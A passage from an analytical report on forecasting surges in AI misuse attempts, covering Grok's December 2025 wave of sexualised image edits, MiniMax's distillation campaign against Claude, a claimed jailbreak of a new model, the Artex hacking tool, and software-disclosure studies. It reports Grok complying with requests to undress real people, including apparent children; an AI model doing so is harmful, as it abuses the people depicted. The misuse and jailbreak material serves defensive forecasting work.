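All these figures also count pictures, so they leave out requests that Grok refused. The number of attempts must have been higher, but it is unknown by how much. Grok seems to have refused few requests at the time.

What counts as a misuse attempt also depends on what xAI and X forbade at the time. X announced its rule against putting real people in bikinis only on 14 January, so under a strict reading the same request might have been permitted on 2 January and forbidden on the 20th. Some sexualised pictures weren't abusive in any case. Indicator saw adult-content creators asking Grok to undress their own photos to profit from the attention, and the Center didn't examine prompts or consent. At the other extreme, the Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, which suggests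 about 23,000 in total. To learn from this episode, a forecaster has to choose one rule and apply it to every day, including the days before the provider adopted it.

Official complaints rose far less than the number of images. Reports of image-based abuse to Australia's online safety regulator doubled from late December, according to the newsletter Deepfake Watch. Those reports come from one country and cover abuse made with any tool, and many victims never file one.

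### The button, the posts and the holiday

The button appeared around Christmas, Musk's posts came on New Year's Eve, and many people had time off throughout. Conger and colleagues write that interest surged on 31 December, which would suggest that Musk's posts were the cause, but the Center's date of 29 December suggests an earlier cause.

The Center worked with 4.6 million images from 29 December to 8 January, and Conger and colleagues with slightly more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. If the two counts are comparable, Grok posted roughly 100,000 to 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, which leaves between 112,000 and 212,000 for the seven days before. The daily number had therefore already grown to between 1.7 and 6 times its earlier level when Musk posted his bikini picture. Afterwards it averaged five to ten times its level on 29 and 30 December.

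So his posts did not start the surge. They may well have enlarged it, but they may also have made little difference. If each public picture inspired more than one further request, requests would have kept multiplying without him, with the same sharp rise after 31 December. The holiday could have contributed to both stages.

Exposure also rose. On 6 January, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images, and Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was captured during the same days. But some of the traffic presumably came from people making or arguing about the images. If so, dividing the number of sexualised images by total traffic would understate the change in behaviour, because the misuse itself had increased the traffic.

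X could probably separate some of these causes with data it already has. Mobile users had been able to edit pictures since April, while website users got an edit button in December. If undressing requests rose equally fast on both, the button was not the main cause. If they rose first and fastest on the website, the button probably mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because people move between phone and computer and imitate what they see on either. A provider planning a launch could make a better comparison by giving the feature to a random tenth of users first, because Musk's followers and people on holiday would then be equally common among users with and without it.

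The end of the surge is even weaker evidence of how long such episodes last, because X cut the surge off on 8 January by restricting the feature. Interest might otherwise have faded in a week or in three months.

### Grok two months later

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok again after X had restricted it. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they repeatedly retrieved the newest exchanges from Grok's public replies page and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated images in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 still had the images available. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had apparently requested intimate imagery of a real person and Grok had complied. One of the researchers reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. The share is 2.94% without the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person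 in the picture.

The difference between the 65% in the January figures and the 3% here does not show that abuse fell, because the two studies measured different things. Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request for intimate imagery, whereas the January estimates counted pictures by what they showed. The Center would count an innocent beach photo edited to add a new sunset as sexualised, but the later study would not. The earlier images also came from a period when anyone could use the feature, while the later conversations came mostly from paying users after X had prohibited the most popular request. Some victims or moderators may have had abusive pictures removed before the researchers could retrieve them.

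The missing images are too few to explain the gap. Even if all 1,436 conversations with missing images were abusive, the share would be below 6%. The differences in definition could explain much more. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored bikini requests after the January restrictions, so abusive pictures probably did decline, though by an unknown amount. Fontana and colleagues decline to say whether prevalence rose or fell, because they have no comparable data from before the restrictions.

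Attempts may have fallen much less than the number of pictures did. The study includes only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so it leaves out users whose requests were all refused. Other users may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which still allowed people to make sexual images in private.

The study shows that abuse continued at a low level after the surge, with no launch to prompt it. The abusive share of image conversations was in the low single digits on most days, but slightly exceeded 6% on one day. The sample averaged about 1,350 image conversations a day, of which about 41 were abusive. If those cases were independent, the daily share would usually fall between about 2% and 4%. But nine users made a fifth of all the abusive requests, so a few heavy users could have produced the peak, and an analyst looking for a cause might well have attributed it to an unrelated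 news story.

### MiniMax and the change of target

A launch can also redirect attackers who are already active, as when MiniMax, the largest of the three Chinese distillers, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't give MiniMax's totals from before and after the launch, so its account would fit either of these invented cases:

| Exchanges per day | Older models | New model | Total |
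|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| After, if MiniMax only changed its target | 52,000 | 48,000 | 100,000 |
| After, if it also expanded the campaign | 78,000 | 72,000 | 150,000 |

In both cases, 48% of the traffic goes to the new model. The company's total misuse pressure is unchanged in the first case and 50% higher in the second. A provider needs to know how the targets have changed to decide where to put its detectors, and needs the total to decide how many reviewers to hire.

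MiniMax had reason to switch because it was training its own product and wanted the abilities of the strongest model it could reach, mainly coding and using software tools. Anthropic checked the timing of the campaign against MiniMax's public product roadmap, so the attacker's launch schedule, like the defender's, may help predict such operations. This single company's response to a single release shows that a determined distiller can react within a day, which helps in deciding when to start monitoring, but it doesn't show how often distillers react that quickly.

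Misuse can also move between companies, but Oh's count suggests that only a small share of Grok's requests would otherwise have gone to websites that specialise in fake nudes. The five other leading sites averaged 79 new images an hour while Grok posted 6,700. Even if each of the five produced 79 and lost an equal number of requests to Grok, that would explain only about 400 of the 6,700. Some users may have come from private apps that nobody could count, but most of the activity on X was probably new.

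### DeepSeek and Claude Fable 5

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app topped Apple's US download chart. On 27 January the company limited new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks on its services. An attempt to overload a company's servers is a conventional cyberattack and doesn't involve asking the model for anything forbidden, so it wouldn't add to a count of misuse attempts. The episode is often cited as an example of a launch that drew attackers, and the timing fits, but DeepSeek's announcement gave no figures, and the very large number of genuine new users that week could also have slowed the service.

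Within 48 hours of the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, someone claimed to have jailbroken it. The speed of the claim fits the idea that people compete to be first, but it is weak evidence of a surge. If people make *n* attempts a day and each has a probability *p* of succeeding, the average wait for the first success is 1 / (*n* × *p*) days. A wait of two days could therefore mean 500 attempts a day with a success rate of one in 1,000, or 50,000 a day against much better safeguards, with a success rate of one in 100,000.

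The claim also needs checking before it counts even as a success, because people online might use "jailbreak" both for a prompt that makes a model swear and for one that gets detailed help with a crime. To measure attempts over time, Anthropic would have to compare the number of flagged conversations in those two days with the number on its older models in the weeks before.

### Launches that made no news

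X had launched nearly the same image-editing feature more quietly in the mobile app by April 2025, and no surge on the scale of December's followed. Some users asked Grok to undress women in photographs that May, but the misuse remained small enough that most people never heard of it. The menu was hard to find, Musk had not yet made a joke of the idea, and the launch did not coincide with Christmas. This comparison makes it unlikely that the ability to edit images was enough on its own to cause the December surge.

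Other launches are harder to classify. OpenAI released a new image model on 16 December 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI releases new image model*), about nine days before Musk promoted the button on X. According to Indicator, Wired found that people had also used OpenAI's and Google's chatbots to make non-consensual sexual images, but this doesn't show whether attempts rose after a launch. ChatGPT answers in private, so journalists can't count the requests it refuses. X launched another Grok-powered photo editor in April 2026 (Engadget, *X has a slightly more functional photo editor now*). That launch would make a good comparison with December because the restrictions were in place by April, but only X has the data on daily requests.

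The public record over-represents launches where the misuse was visible, successful and very large. Suppose that AI companies launch 100 products in a year and that a surge follows ten of them. Journalists write about eight of the ten surges and ignore the 90 quiet launches, because ordinary use isn't news. A forecaster who collects examples from the news finds eight launches, all followed by surges, and may conclude that a surge is almost certain after a launch, when the true frequency is 10%. If surges occur in 4% of other weeks, a launch makes a surge 2.5 times as likely. That increase is useful for forecasting, but a surge after any given launch would still be unlikely.

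News coverage distorts estimates of surge size in the same way. Grok's 14-fold rise became famous because it was so extreme, so using it as the typical effect of a launch would lead to overestimates.

A provider can avoid both errors by listing all its past launches, including the unremarkable ones, before looking at the counts, and then checking what happened after each launch. The 25% in the invented provider's forecast could come from such a list if two of eight earlier launches had a surge in their launch week.

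## Surges after news events, elections, conflicts and holidays

A provider can't schedule wars, elections or killings as it does its own launches. Some of the best daily data on how attackers respond to such events come from Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, though they cover attacks on websites rather than on AI systems.

### Website attacks in two wars

Many commentators expected volunteer hackers to play a large part in the war in Ukraine. To test this, a Cambridge-led team counted two simple kinds of attack from January to June 2022 (Vu, Thomas and colleagues, *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, 2022). The first was website defacement, in which someone breaks into a site and replaces its content with a message. Defacers report their successes to public archives to gain a reputation. The team collected about 358,000 of these reports and kept 274,963 after removing duplicates and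 doubtful claims. The second was denial of service, in which someone floods a website with traffic so that ordinary visitors can't reach it. The team's honeypots (decoy servers) recorded 1.7 million of these attacks.

The first big wave of defacements hit Russian websites about seven hours after Russia's invasion of Ukraine began. Russian sites suffered 209 defacements that day, 14.48% of the world total, compared with 0.60% the day before. Defacements of Ukrainian sites peaked two days later at 69. Both were back to normal after about two weeks. Denial-of-service attacks on Russia didn't rise until 2 March, six days after the invasion, and stayed high for about a month. News of the invasion therefore gave almost no lead time for the defacements but nearly a week for the denial-of-service attacks.

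A single defacer made 178 of the 209 attacks in the first peak. Without that person, Russia's share of defacements would have been about 2.5%, four times the previous day's share instead of 24 times. Some of the others had changed targets, since the US share fell from 38% to 22% overnight. A company hosting Russian websites would have seen a surge that was barely visible in the worldwide total. One defacer told Vu and colleagues, "I join fast and leave fast", and they conclude that most participants ran out of easy targets or got bored.

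The same data contain peaks that had nothing to do with the news. On 25 May Russian sites suffered 771 defacements, far more than on the day of the invasion, because one attacker had broken into a server that hosted 760 websites. On 1 February four defacers hit 187 Ukrainian sites, for no reason the researchers know of. An analyst looking back could easily mistake that peak for an early sign of the invasion.

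*Yet Another Diminishing Spark* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2025), by three of the same researchers, applied the same method to the war between Israel and Hamas. Defacements of Israeli sites began within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023 and peaked at nearly 140 a day on 19 October. After three weeks, only about five defacers were still active. Defacers hit 1,791 Israeli sites but only 25 Palestinian ones. A forecaster relying on the Ukraine war would have got the timing roughly right but badly misjudged the size, since denial-of-service attacks ran at a fifteenth to a twentieth of the level in that war.

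Misuse attempts on chatbots could plausibly rise and fade in a similar way, because copying a jailbreak prompt takes as little skill as running a ready-made hacking tool. But the motive may not carry over, because defacers want the public to see their success on the enemy's website, and a chatbot conversation is private.

### Events with and without a reaction

In *Offline events and online hate* (2023), Lupu, Sear and colleagues studied a different kind of abuse over a longer period. They collected 59 million posts written between June 2019 and December 2020 in 1,150 online hate communities on six platforms. They trained a classifier to recognise seven types of hate speech, such as racism and antisemitism.

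After a police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020, racist posts rose by 250% within about a week. They were still at roughly double their earlier level at the end of the year, so this reaction faded more slowly than the defacers' did. Ten weeks before Floyd's death, police in Louisville had shot and killed Breonna Taylor in her home, but the communities where these posts appeared hardly discussed it. Both events were police killings of Black Americans, so a forecaster who sorted events by type would have given them the same probability of a surge. Lupu and colleagues suggest that media attention explains much of the difference, since Taylor died just as the first COVID-19 lockdowns filled the news.

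Heavy news coverage of an event doesn't guarantee a rise in abuse. The shootings at Atlanta spas in March 2021 were national news, but the rate of racist tweets about Asian people did not change noticeably, according to *Solidarity and strife after the Atlanta spa shootings*. The share of tweets expressing solidarity rose from 22.7% to 27.2%, then returned to its earlier level within about two weeks.

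None of this gives the probability that a given kind of event will cause a surge. Lupu and colleagues took the largest spikes in their data and read 500 hateful posts from each to find out what had happened. This is a sensible way to explain spikes, but it leaves out most of the events that caused none. They also caution that their analysis can't establish that the events caused the spikes.

Their results for the US election of November 2020 show why exposure matters. The number of hateful posts rose, but their share of all posts fell because people were posting more about everything. The type of abuse was hard to foresee. Hate speech about sexual orientation and gender identity more than doubled, although neither had been prominent in the campaign, while racist posts changed little. A provider that watched only for fake ballots and forged speeches might have missed the largest increase.

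### OpenAI's election figure

For AI systems, the evidence on elections is much thinner. OpenAI estimates that in the month before the US election of 5 November 2024, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz. OpenAI's safeguards covered any image of a real person, so the count would presumably include harmless requests, such as one for a birthday card with a cartoon of Biden, although Euronews (2024) described them as requests for deepfakes.

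ChatGPT refused about 8,300 such requests a day on average. OpenAI gave no figure for an ordinary month, so we can't tell whether this was a surge. Trump and Biden were already famous, and people may have asked for pictures of them just as often in June.

Daily figures are also missing, so we can't tell from the total of 250,000 refusals whether there was a surge within the month. ChatGPT might have refused about 8,300 requests every day, or 5,000 a day for 25 days and 25,000 a day for the last five. In the second case, the final week would have had 135,000 refusals, almost four times the 35,000 of each earlier week.

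Ordinary use of ChatGPT for election questions clearly peaked around election day. About two million responses on that day and the next directed users to reliable sources of news. The Decoder reports three million such election queries in total, so if both figures count the same thing, two-thirds came in those two days. If image requests followed the same pattern, refusals could have risen even if users were no more inclined to misuse the system.

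OpenAI's later threat reports can't fill this gap because they describe single operations. Daily counts of refusals and image requests from August to December 2024 would be enough to answer the question.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, attackers increasingly used AI to break into ordinary computer systems. A break-in adds to a provider's count of misuse attempts only if the attacker used that provider's model against its rules. Attacks that use a model downloaded and run on the attacker's own computer don't add to any provider's count.

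On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), which covers the statement, gives no counts. Three weeks earlier the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws when he gave that warning, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). The two statements don't cover quite the same thing, but the agency's later one implies that AI-assisted attacks had already been rising for about two months when Horne spoke.

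Japan has figures. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, which released preliminary statistics for the first time that autumn. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give these numbers, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period | Reports of unauthorised access | Reports per day |
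|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1 to 16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold from September to October, but one attack can produce many reports. When someone breaks into a cloud service, every company that stored data there may have to file its own. An attack on the Japanese firm Plaid on 13 November affected about 2,200 companies. If each of them filed a report, those reports would outnumber the 2,094 filed from the preceding April to mid-October.

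Such cases became more common during the same months. A private survey in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) found that fewer than ten breaches a month hit providers of cloud services for businesses until the summer, but 52 of the 237 breaches in November did. The number of reports per attack was therefore probably rising along with the number of attacks. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı* (2026) gives a count of 193 incidents in October, 2.4 times as many as in September. The regulator's figures suggest a rise about twice as steep.

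Better reporting may explain another part of the increase. Companies must report within three to five days of *discovering* a breach, so a report from October may concern a break-in from August. By 12 October Japan's ruling party was speaking of a state of emergency in cyberspace (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). This was midway through the sixteen days with 830 reports, and the alarm presumably led some companies to search their logs. The alarm can't explain the whole rise, because reports had been increasing every month since July.

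The obvious candidate for a triggering event is Artex, a free program that can turn any large language model into a hacking tool. Its developer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in August. According to Greig (2026), *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, he said on 8 October that criminals were abusing it, and he later removed it, but copies kept spreading. The FBI says malicious use began no later than August and that more than 1,600 Artex control panels were visible on the internet by early November (JC Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). In late November, several people were still offering the program for download (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*).

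Artex's release in August is consistent with a rise that began in September. It is less consistent with the timing in Japan, where monthly reports passed 200 in July after staying below that number all spring. Artex may have accelerated the rise there, but it can't have started it. The NCSC also names five other programs of the same kind and expects such tools to appear and disappear.

These programs need a model to run on, and the NCSC's explanation combines them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model, and the resellers sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Both make attacks cheaper, but neither began on a particular date, so they would explain a gradual rise better than the jump in October.

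A new model from a leading company could also have been the trigger. In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which draws attention to the rapid progress of the most capable models. But in its November statement, the NCSC described the weaknesses under attack as old and said the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. This makes a sudden leap in skill a less likely cause of the autumn rise. Companies released models so often in 2026 that a forecaster could find a release shortly before almost any increase.

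The most likely explanation is that attackers had ready-made tools and cheap models, and shared cloud services and public alarm probably inflated the Japanese figures. AI providers could test part of this by checking whether their filters flagged more hacking requests from September onwards. An increase would suggest that attackers mainly used resold access, while a steady number of flags as break-ins multiplied would suggest that they mainly used open models.

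### How news misleads a forecaster

News can cause real misuse attempts, as Musk's posts about Grok may have done. News also changes what people search for, report and ask about, and these changes can look like misuse attempts in the data.

Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot explained how to pick a lock, and the hypothetical provider's filter flags 30,000 conversations that week instead of 14,000. Some users are trying the trick themselves, which counts as misuse even if they are only curious. Others are harmlessly pasting in the article and asking whether it is true. If reviewers find that 6,000 of the flags are harmless, the other 24,000 are real attempts, which is below the threshold of 28,000 even though the total number of flags was above it.

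Two news stories can also coincide by chance. The FBI published its alert about Artex on Friday 13 November 2026, during a run of outages that included Microsoft 365 and a nationwide halt to US flights. Stanton (2026) points out in *What is ARTEX?* that no evidence has linked the outages to Artex. A forecaster compiling a history of attacks from that week's headlines would probably have recorded the outages as a wave of AI attacks on American infrastructure.

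Google Flu Trends is the classic example of search data producing a wrong forecast. Google launched it in November 2008 to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms, a week or two before the official figures were published. Engineers compared the 50 million most common searches with past flu data and kept the 45 that matched best. For the years used to build the model, its estimates accounted for 91% of the week-to-week variation in the official figures.

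*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with the records of doctors and hospitals. Google's model missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, detecting only about 3% of the extra illness that doctors recorded across the country. Google had trained the model on winter epidemics, and this one came in April. Google revised the model that September, but the new version overestimated flu in the 2012–13 season. At the season's peak, it estimated that 10.6% of visits to the doctor were for flu-like illness, when the true figure was 6.1%. Over the whole season, it overestimated the extra illness 2.7-fold.

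The usual measure of accuracy did not show this. The estimates still accounted for 90% of the weekly variation in that season, because the measure reflects only whether two series rise and fall together. A forecast that is always twice the true value gets a perfect score, but it would be useless to someone who needs to know whether misuse attempts will exceed 28,000.

News coverage probably contributed to the overestimates. *Social media*, a review of methods for tracking outbreaks, attributes them partly to prominent news coverage of flu, which led healthy people to search for it. A local study, *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance*, found that media reports about flu and Google's estimates rose sharply together around May 2009, while flu cases and calls to a nurses' telephone line did not. Flu searches also jumped when COVID-19 arrived, without a matching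 rise in flu (*United States Influenza Search Patterns Since the Emergence of COVID-19*).

News coverage can't fully explain the errors in Google's flu estimates. From August 2011 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and flu did not stay on the front page for all of those two years. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related terms, which produced more of the searches that the model counted. A filter update could similarly change the number of flags an AI provider records. For much of the time Google published the estimates, projecting forward official figures that were already three weeks old would have been more accurate. Google stopped publishing them in 2015.

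Before a provider uses the number of searches for "jailbreak" or of articles about AI crime to forecast misuse attempts, it should check whether adding these numbers improves on a forecast made from its own recent counts of attempts. It should also look for a measure that, like the nurses' telephone line, tracks the real problem rather than news coverage. One candidate is the number of attempts from accounts that the filter had already flagged before a news story appeared, since these users didn't get the idea from the story.

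### Holidays

There are good reasons to expect more misuse attempts during holidays. Teenagers have time to experiment, and some attackers prefer moments when a target's staff are away or its customers are at home. The Telegram channel that coordinated volunteer attacks on Russia, for instance, often listed food delivery and entertainment services as targets at weekends. But the two Christmas episodes described earlier, Grok's surge and the honeypot sessions, are poor evidence of a holiday increase because both have other possible explanations.

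Holidays also change how much people use AI systems. If conversations with an office assistant fall by 30% over Christmas and the number of misuse attempts stays the same, the rate of attempts per conversation rises by 43%.

A provider with three years of data has only three observations of Christmas. It can learn more by comparing countries. US Thanksgiving, for example, is an ordinary Thursday in Germany. If misuse attempts rise that day among American users but not German users, the holiday is a more likely cause than international news.

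### How much warning each event gives

For elections and holidays, a provider can decide in advance which days to compare and how many reviewers to schedule. After unscheduled events, such as wars, killings and the publication of hacking tools, the time between the event and the rise varies a great deal:

| Event | Notice of the date | Time from the event to the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Months or years | Unknown for AI systems; the rise may come before the vote |
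| Public holiday | Years | Unknown |
| Invasion of Ukraine | None that the public could rely on | 7 hours for defacements, 6 days for denial-of-service attacks |
| Hamas attack on Israel | None | A few hours for defacements, with the peak after 12 days |
| Killing of George Floyd | None | Days for racist posts |
| Release of Artex | None | Perhaps a few weeks, if Artex contributed to the rise |

Some events fall between these groups. For example, a court may announce the date of a verdict a week ahead, but nobody outside the court knows what the verdict will be.

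An unscheduled event can still help forecasters predict later surges. Russia invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. A forecast made the next day for the week starting Monday 28 February would have come too late for the main peak in defacements of Russian sites. But it would have given five days' warning of the rise in denial-of-service attacks on Russia, which began on Wednesday 2 March and peaked on Sunday 6 March.

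## Surges after attack methods are published

Unlike a war or an election, which gives people a reason to attack, a published attack method gives them the means. People with no plan to attack may also try it because it is new. For more than two decades, researchers have counted attacks on software flaws before and after such disclosures. For jailbreaks, they have counted the posts but not the attempts that follow, so a forecaster has to start from the software findings and judge how far they apply.

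### Software attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, picked 328 software flaws at random from a public catalogue. They watched 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period, a flaw was secret, public without a patch (a correction from the software's maker), or public with one. They estimated the effect of publication by comparing the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next with the change for flaws that were still secret.

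By this method, publishing a flaw added an average of 0.74 attacks a day per computer. The figure appears to contain a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but this was counted as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect drops to about 0.25, which is less than the paper's standard error of 0.33. A regression in the same paper gives 0.11. The estimates for patching a flaw that is already public vary even more. One method gives a fall of 0.48 attacks a day, another a rise of 0.17, and a third a fall of about 31, although published flaws without a patch averaged only 0.45 attacks a day over the whole study.

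Arora and colleagues found that attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the observation periods, so most disclosures were followed by no observed attacks. When attacks did occur, the first came on average 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days after if a patch was released at the same time. They conclude that patches help attackers build their tools, presumably because a patch shows where the flaw was.

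*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study that found much larger rises. The study used data from 11 million computers to examine 18 Windows flaws that attackers were already using in secret. The secret attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and after disclosure their volume at least doubled and rose by a factor of up to 100,000. However, the researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the unit changed at disclosure. The starting counts were also low. Attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws had reached fewer than 1,000 computers before disclosure, and for several flaws they had reached only one, in which case a few hundred attacks afterwards amount to a rise of several hundred times.

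Those 18 flaws were also unrepresentative, because attackers were already using them before they were announced. Most flaws in the public catalogue have no recorded attacks.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares attacks after full and limited disclosure of software flaws. In full disclosure, the finder tells everyone at once. In limited disclosure, the finder first tells the software's maker or security companies so that they can prepare. The study used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the same title. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner and reached more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

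The attacks also ended sooner. In an LSE Business Review article, the two researchers take this as a sign that full disclosure speeds up defenders too, since attackers drop a method once it stops working.

Surges may still be forecastable when the total number of attempts is unchanged, because a surge depends on timing as well as volume. Suppose that a published jailbreak brings the invented provider 30,000 extra attempts. If they are spread evenly over ten weeks, they raise the weekly count from 14,000 to 17,000, well below the surge threshold of 28,000. If they are split evenly between the first two weeks, they raise the count to 29,000 in each, and both weeks count as surges.

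Full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people were reporting many flaws. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose busy periods because security staff have to divide their effort. If that carries over to AI, a jailbreak published in the same week as five others could be more dangerous than one published alone, and a forecaster who added up their separate effects would underestimate the rise. But the comparison covers only two ways of making a flaw public, so a forecaster can't use it to estimate how many attacks there would have been if the flaw had stayed secret.

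A third way to disclose a flaw is to sell it to a programme that passes the details to the maker. Ransbotham (2008), in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation*, found that attackers were just as likely to exploit flaws sold this way eventually, but less likely to do so in the first week, and that there were fewer alerts overall. A forecaster who treats every disclosure as the same kind of event would average these cases with full disclosures and get the timing wrong for both.

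### Log4Shell over four years

*A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly four years, while most disclosure studies follow a flaw for weeks or months. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to log what they do. It became public on 10 December 2021. An attacker who got a specially written line of text into a log could make the server fetch and run a program of the attacker's choice.

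The researchers ran a network telescope, a block of internet addresses that host no services, so nobody has an ordinary reason to connect to them. Their telescope had 209 addresses in India and answered just enough of each connection to record what the sender was trying to do. By the end of October 2025, it had recorded 704,407 connections containing attempts to exploit Log4Shell. About 93% carried commands to run or download something, so most did more than check for vulnerable machines.

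Attempts rose sharply as soon as the flaw became public, as a forecaster would expect. But the highest peak came in May and June 2023, about a year and a half later. Singh and colleagues give the 2023 total, and the other totals here follow from their figures for each country:

| Period | Attempts | Largest source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to December 2022 | at least 65,000 | United States, with 24% in 2021 and 33% in 2022 |
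| 2023 | 404,329 | Poland, with 95% from six addresses |
| 2024 | about 55,000 | Bulgaria, with 61% from eight addresses |
| January to October 2025 | up to 179,000 | Germany, with 99% from 24 addresses |

More than half of the attempts in four years came in 2023, and nearly all of those came from six addresses. Without the Polish traffic, 2023 had about 19,400 attempts, or 1,600 a month, compared with at least 5,000 a month in the first year after disclosure. So attempts from everyone else declined over time. The later peaks probably reflect a few operators who started a script, much like the two addresses behind most of GreyNoise's honeypot sessions.

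Singh and colleagues also point out that activity was highest between March and June in every year. Forecasters may not be able to treat this as a seasonal pattern, because a handful of addresses produced the peaks in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The same peaks would have appeared if three operators had each happened to start in spring.

The telescope's location matters too. The Indian telescope's counts for 2022 had a correlation of 0.59 with those of an American telescope and 0.63 with those of a European one, so the foreign counts account for only 35% and 40% of the variation in the Indian ones, respectively. People monitoring the same flaw from different countries could therefore disagree about which months had surges.

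The attempts also changed form. In late 2021 and early 2022, about 72% used the attack text in its plain form. As defenders started to block that text, attackers disguised it, and the plain share fell year after year. Singh and colleagues could keep counting only because their software undid the disguises before looking for the attack. A filter that recognised only the plain form would have missed a larger share of attempts each year, which would have looked like a fall in attacks.

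### More disclosures without more exploited flaws

Project Glasswing offers a counterexample. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving eleven large US organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws with little human help. IBM joined in May. The organisations used the model to search their own and open-source software, and then published many more flaws than before. If each disclosure brings a fixed number of attacks, attacks on these firms' products should have risen in proportion.

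*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the 13 Glasswing firms, including Anthropic, with two groups. The first was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models. Relative to this group, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm per month.

The Chinese firms are a poor comparison for attacks, however, because security companies tend to notice attacks on Chinese products late. Half of the known cases came to light more than 175 days after the flaw was published, while the typical case at the Glasswing firms was known on the day of publication. Only eight Chinese flaws were recorded as exploited within three months of publication, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms. So Mosk also used a comparison group of 26 large firms from outside China, whose cases come to light about as quickly as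 Glasswing cases. Some of these 26 may have gained access when Anthropic expanded the programme on 2 June, so this comparison has to stop at the end of May, after only two months.

The number of exploited flaws did not change relative to these 26 firms. Of the flaws that the 13 Glasswing firms published each month, about 6.5 were under attack within three months, both before and after the launch, even though the firms published at least two thirds more flaws after it. Before the launch they published about 340 flaws a month, so the exploited share was 6.5 / 340, or 1.9%. With two thirds more disclosures, the share would be 6.5 / 570, or 1.1%, a fall of 40% without any change in what attackers did. Mosk's own estimate of the fall is about two thirds, but the data are too sparse to distinguish the two estimates.

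They are also too sparse to show that nothing changed. Mosk can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. The study counts each exploited flaw once, however many times attackers used it, so the volume of attacks could have gone up or down without affecting the result.

Still, more disclosures need not bring more attacks. The model found flaws by reading code, so attackers had mostly not been using them, and publication usually comes with a fix. Attackers also have limited time, so given twice as many flaws, they may pick only the best few. Mosk found that public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two thirds, in line with disclosures. Researchers were writing more demonstrations of how to attack, but the number of flaws detected under attack did not rise.

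The number of publications is therefore a weak predictor on its own. One disclosure can greatly increase attacks on a particular flaw, while the hundredth disclosure of the month adds nothing to the total number of attacks.

Studies like this one depend on catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and the dates in those catalogues can show surges that never happened. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined exploitation dates for 3,756 flaws in a public database and found that 1,041 of them, or 28%, fell on days when a catalogue had listed or imported many entries at once. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed 287 flaws on the day it opened its catalogue in November 2021. An import of past records from a network of decoy systems, or honeypots, added 324 flaws on a single day in October 2023. In both cases, attackers had started exploiting the flaws earlier, often by years. Only 875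 of the 3,756 dates recorded when a honeypot first observed an attack.

Their first attempt at the measurement was even worse, because 40% of its exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code. Anyone using those dates to test whether published code leads to attacks would have found that publication and attack fell on the same day, because both dates came from the same record.

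### What jailbreak collections count

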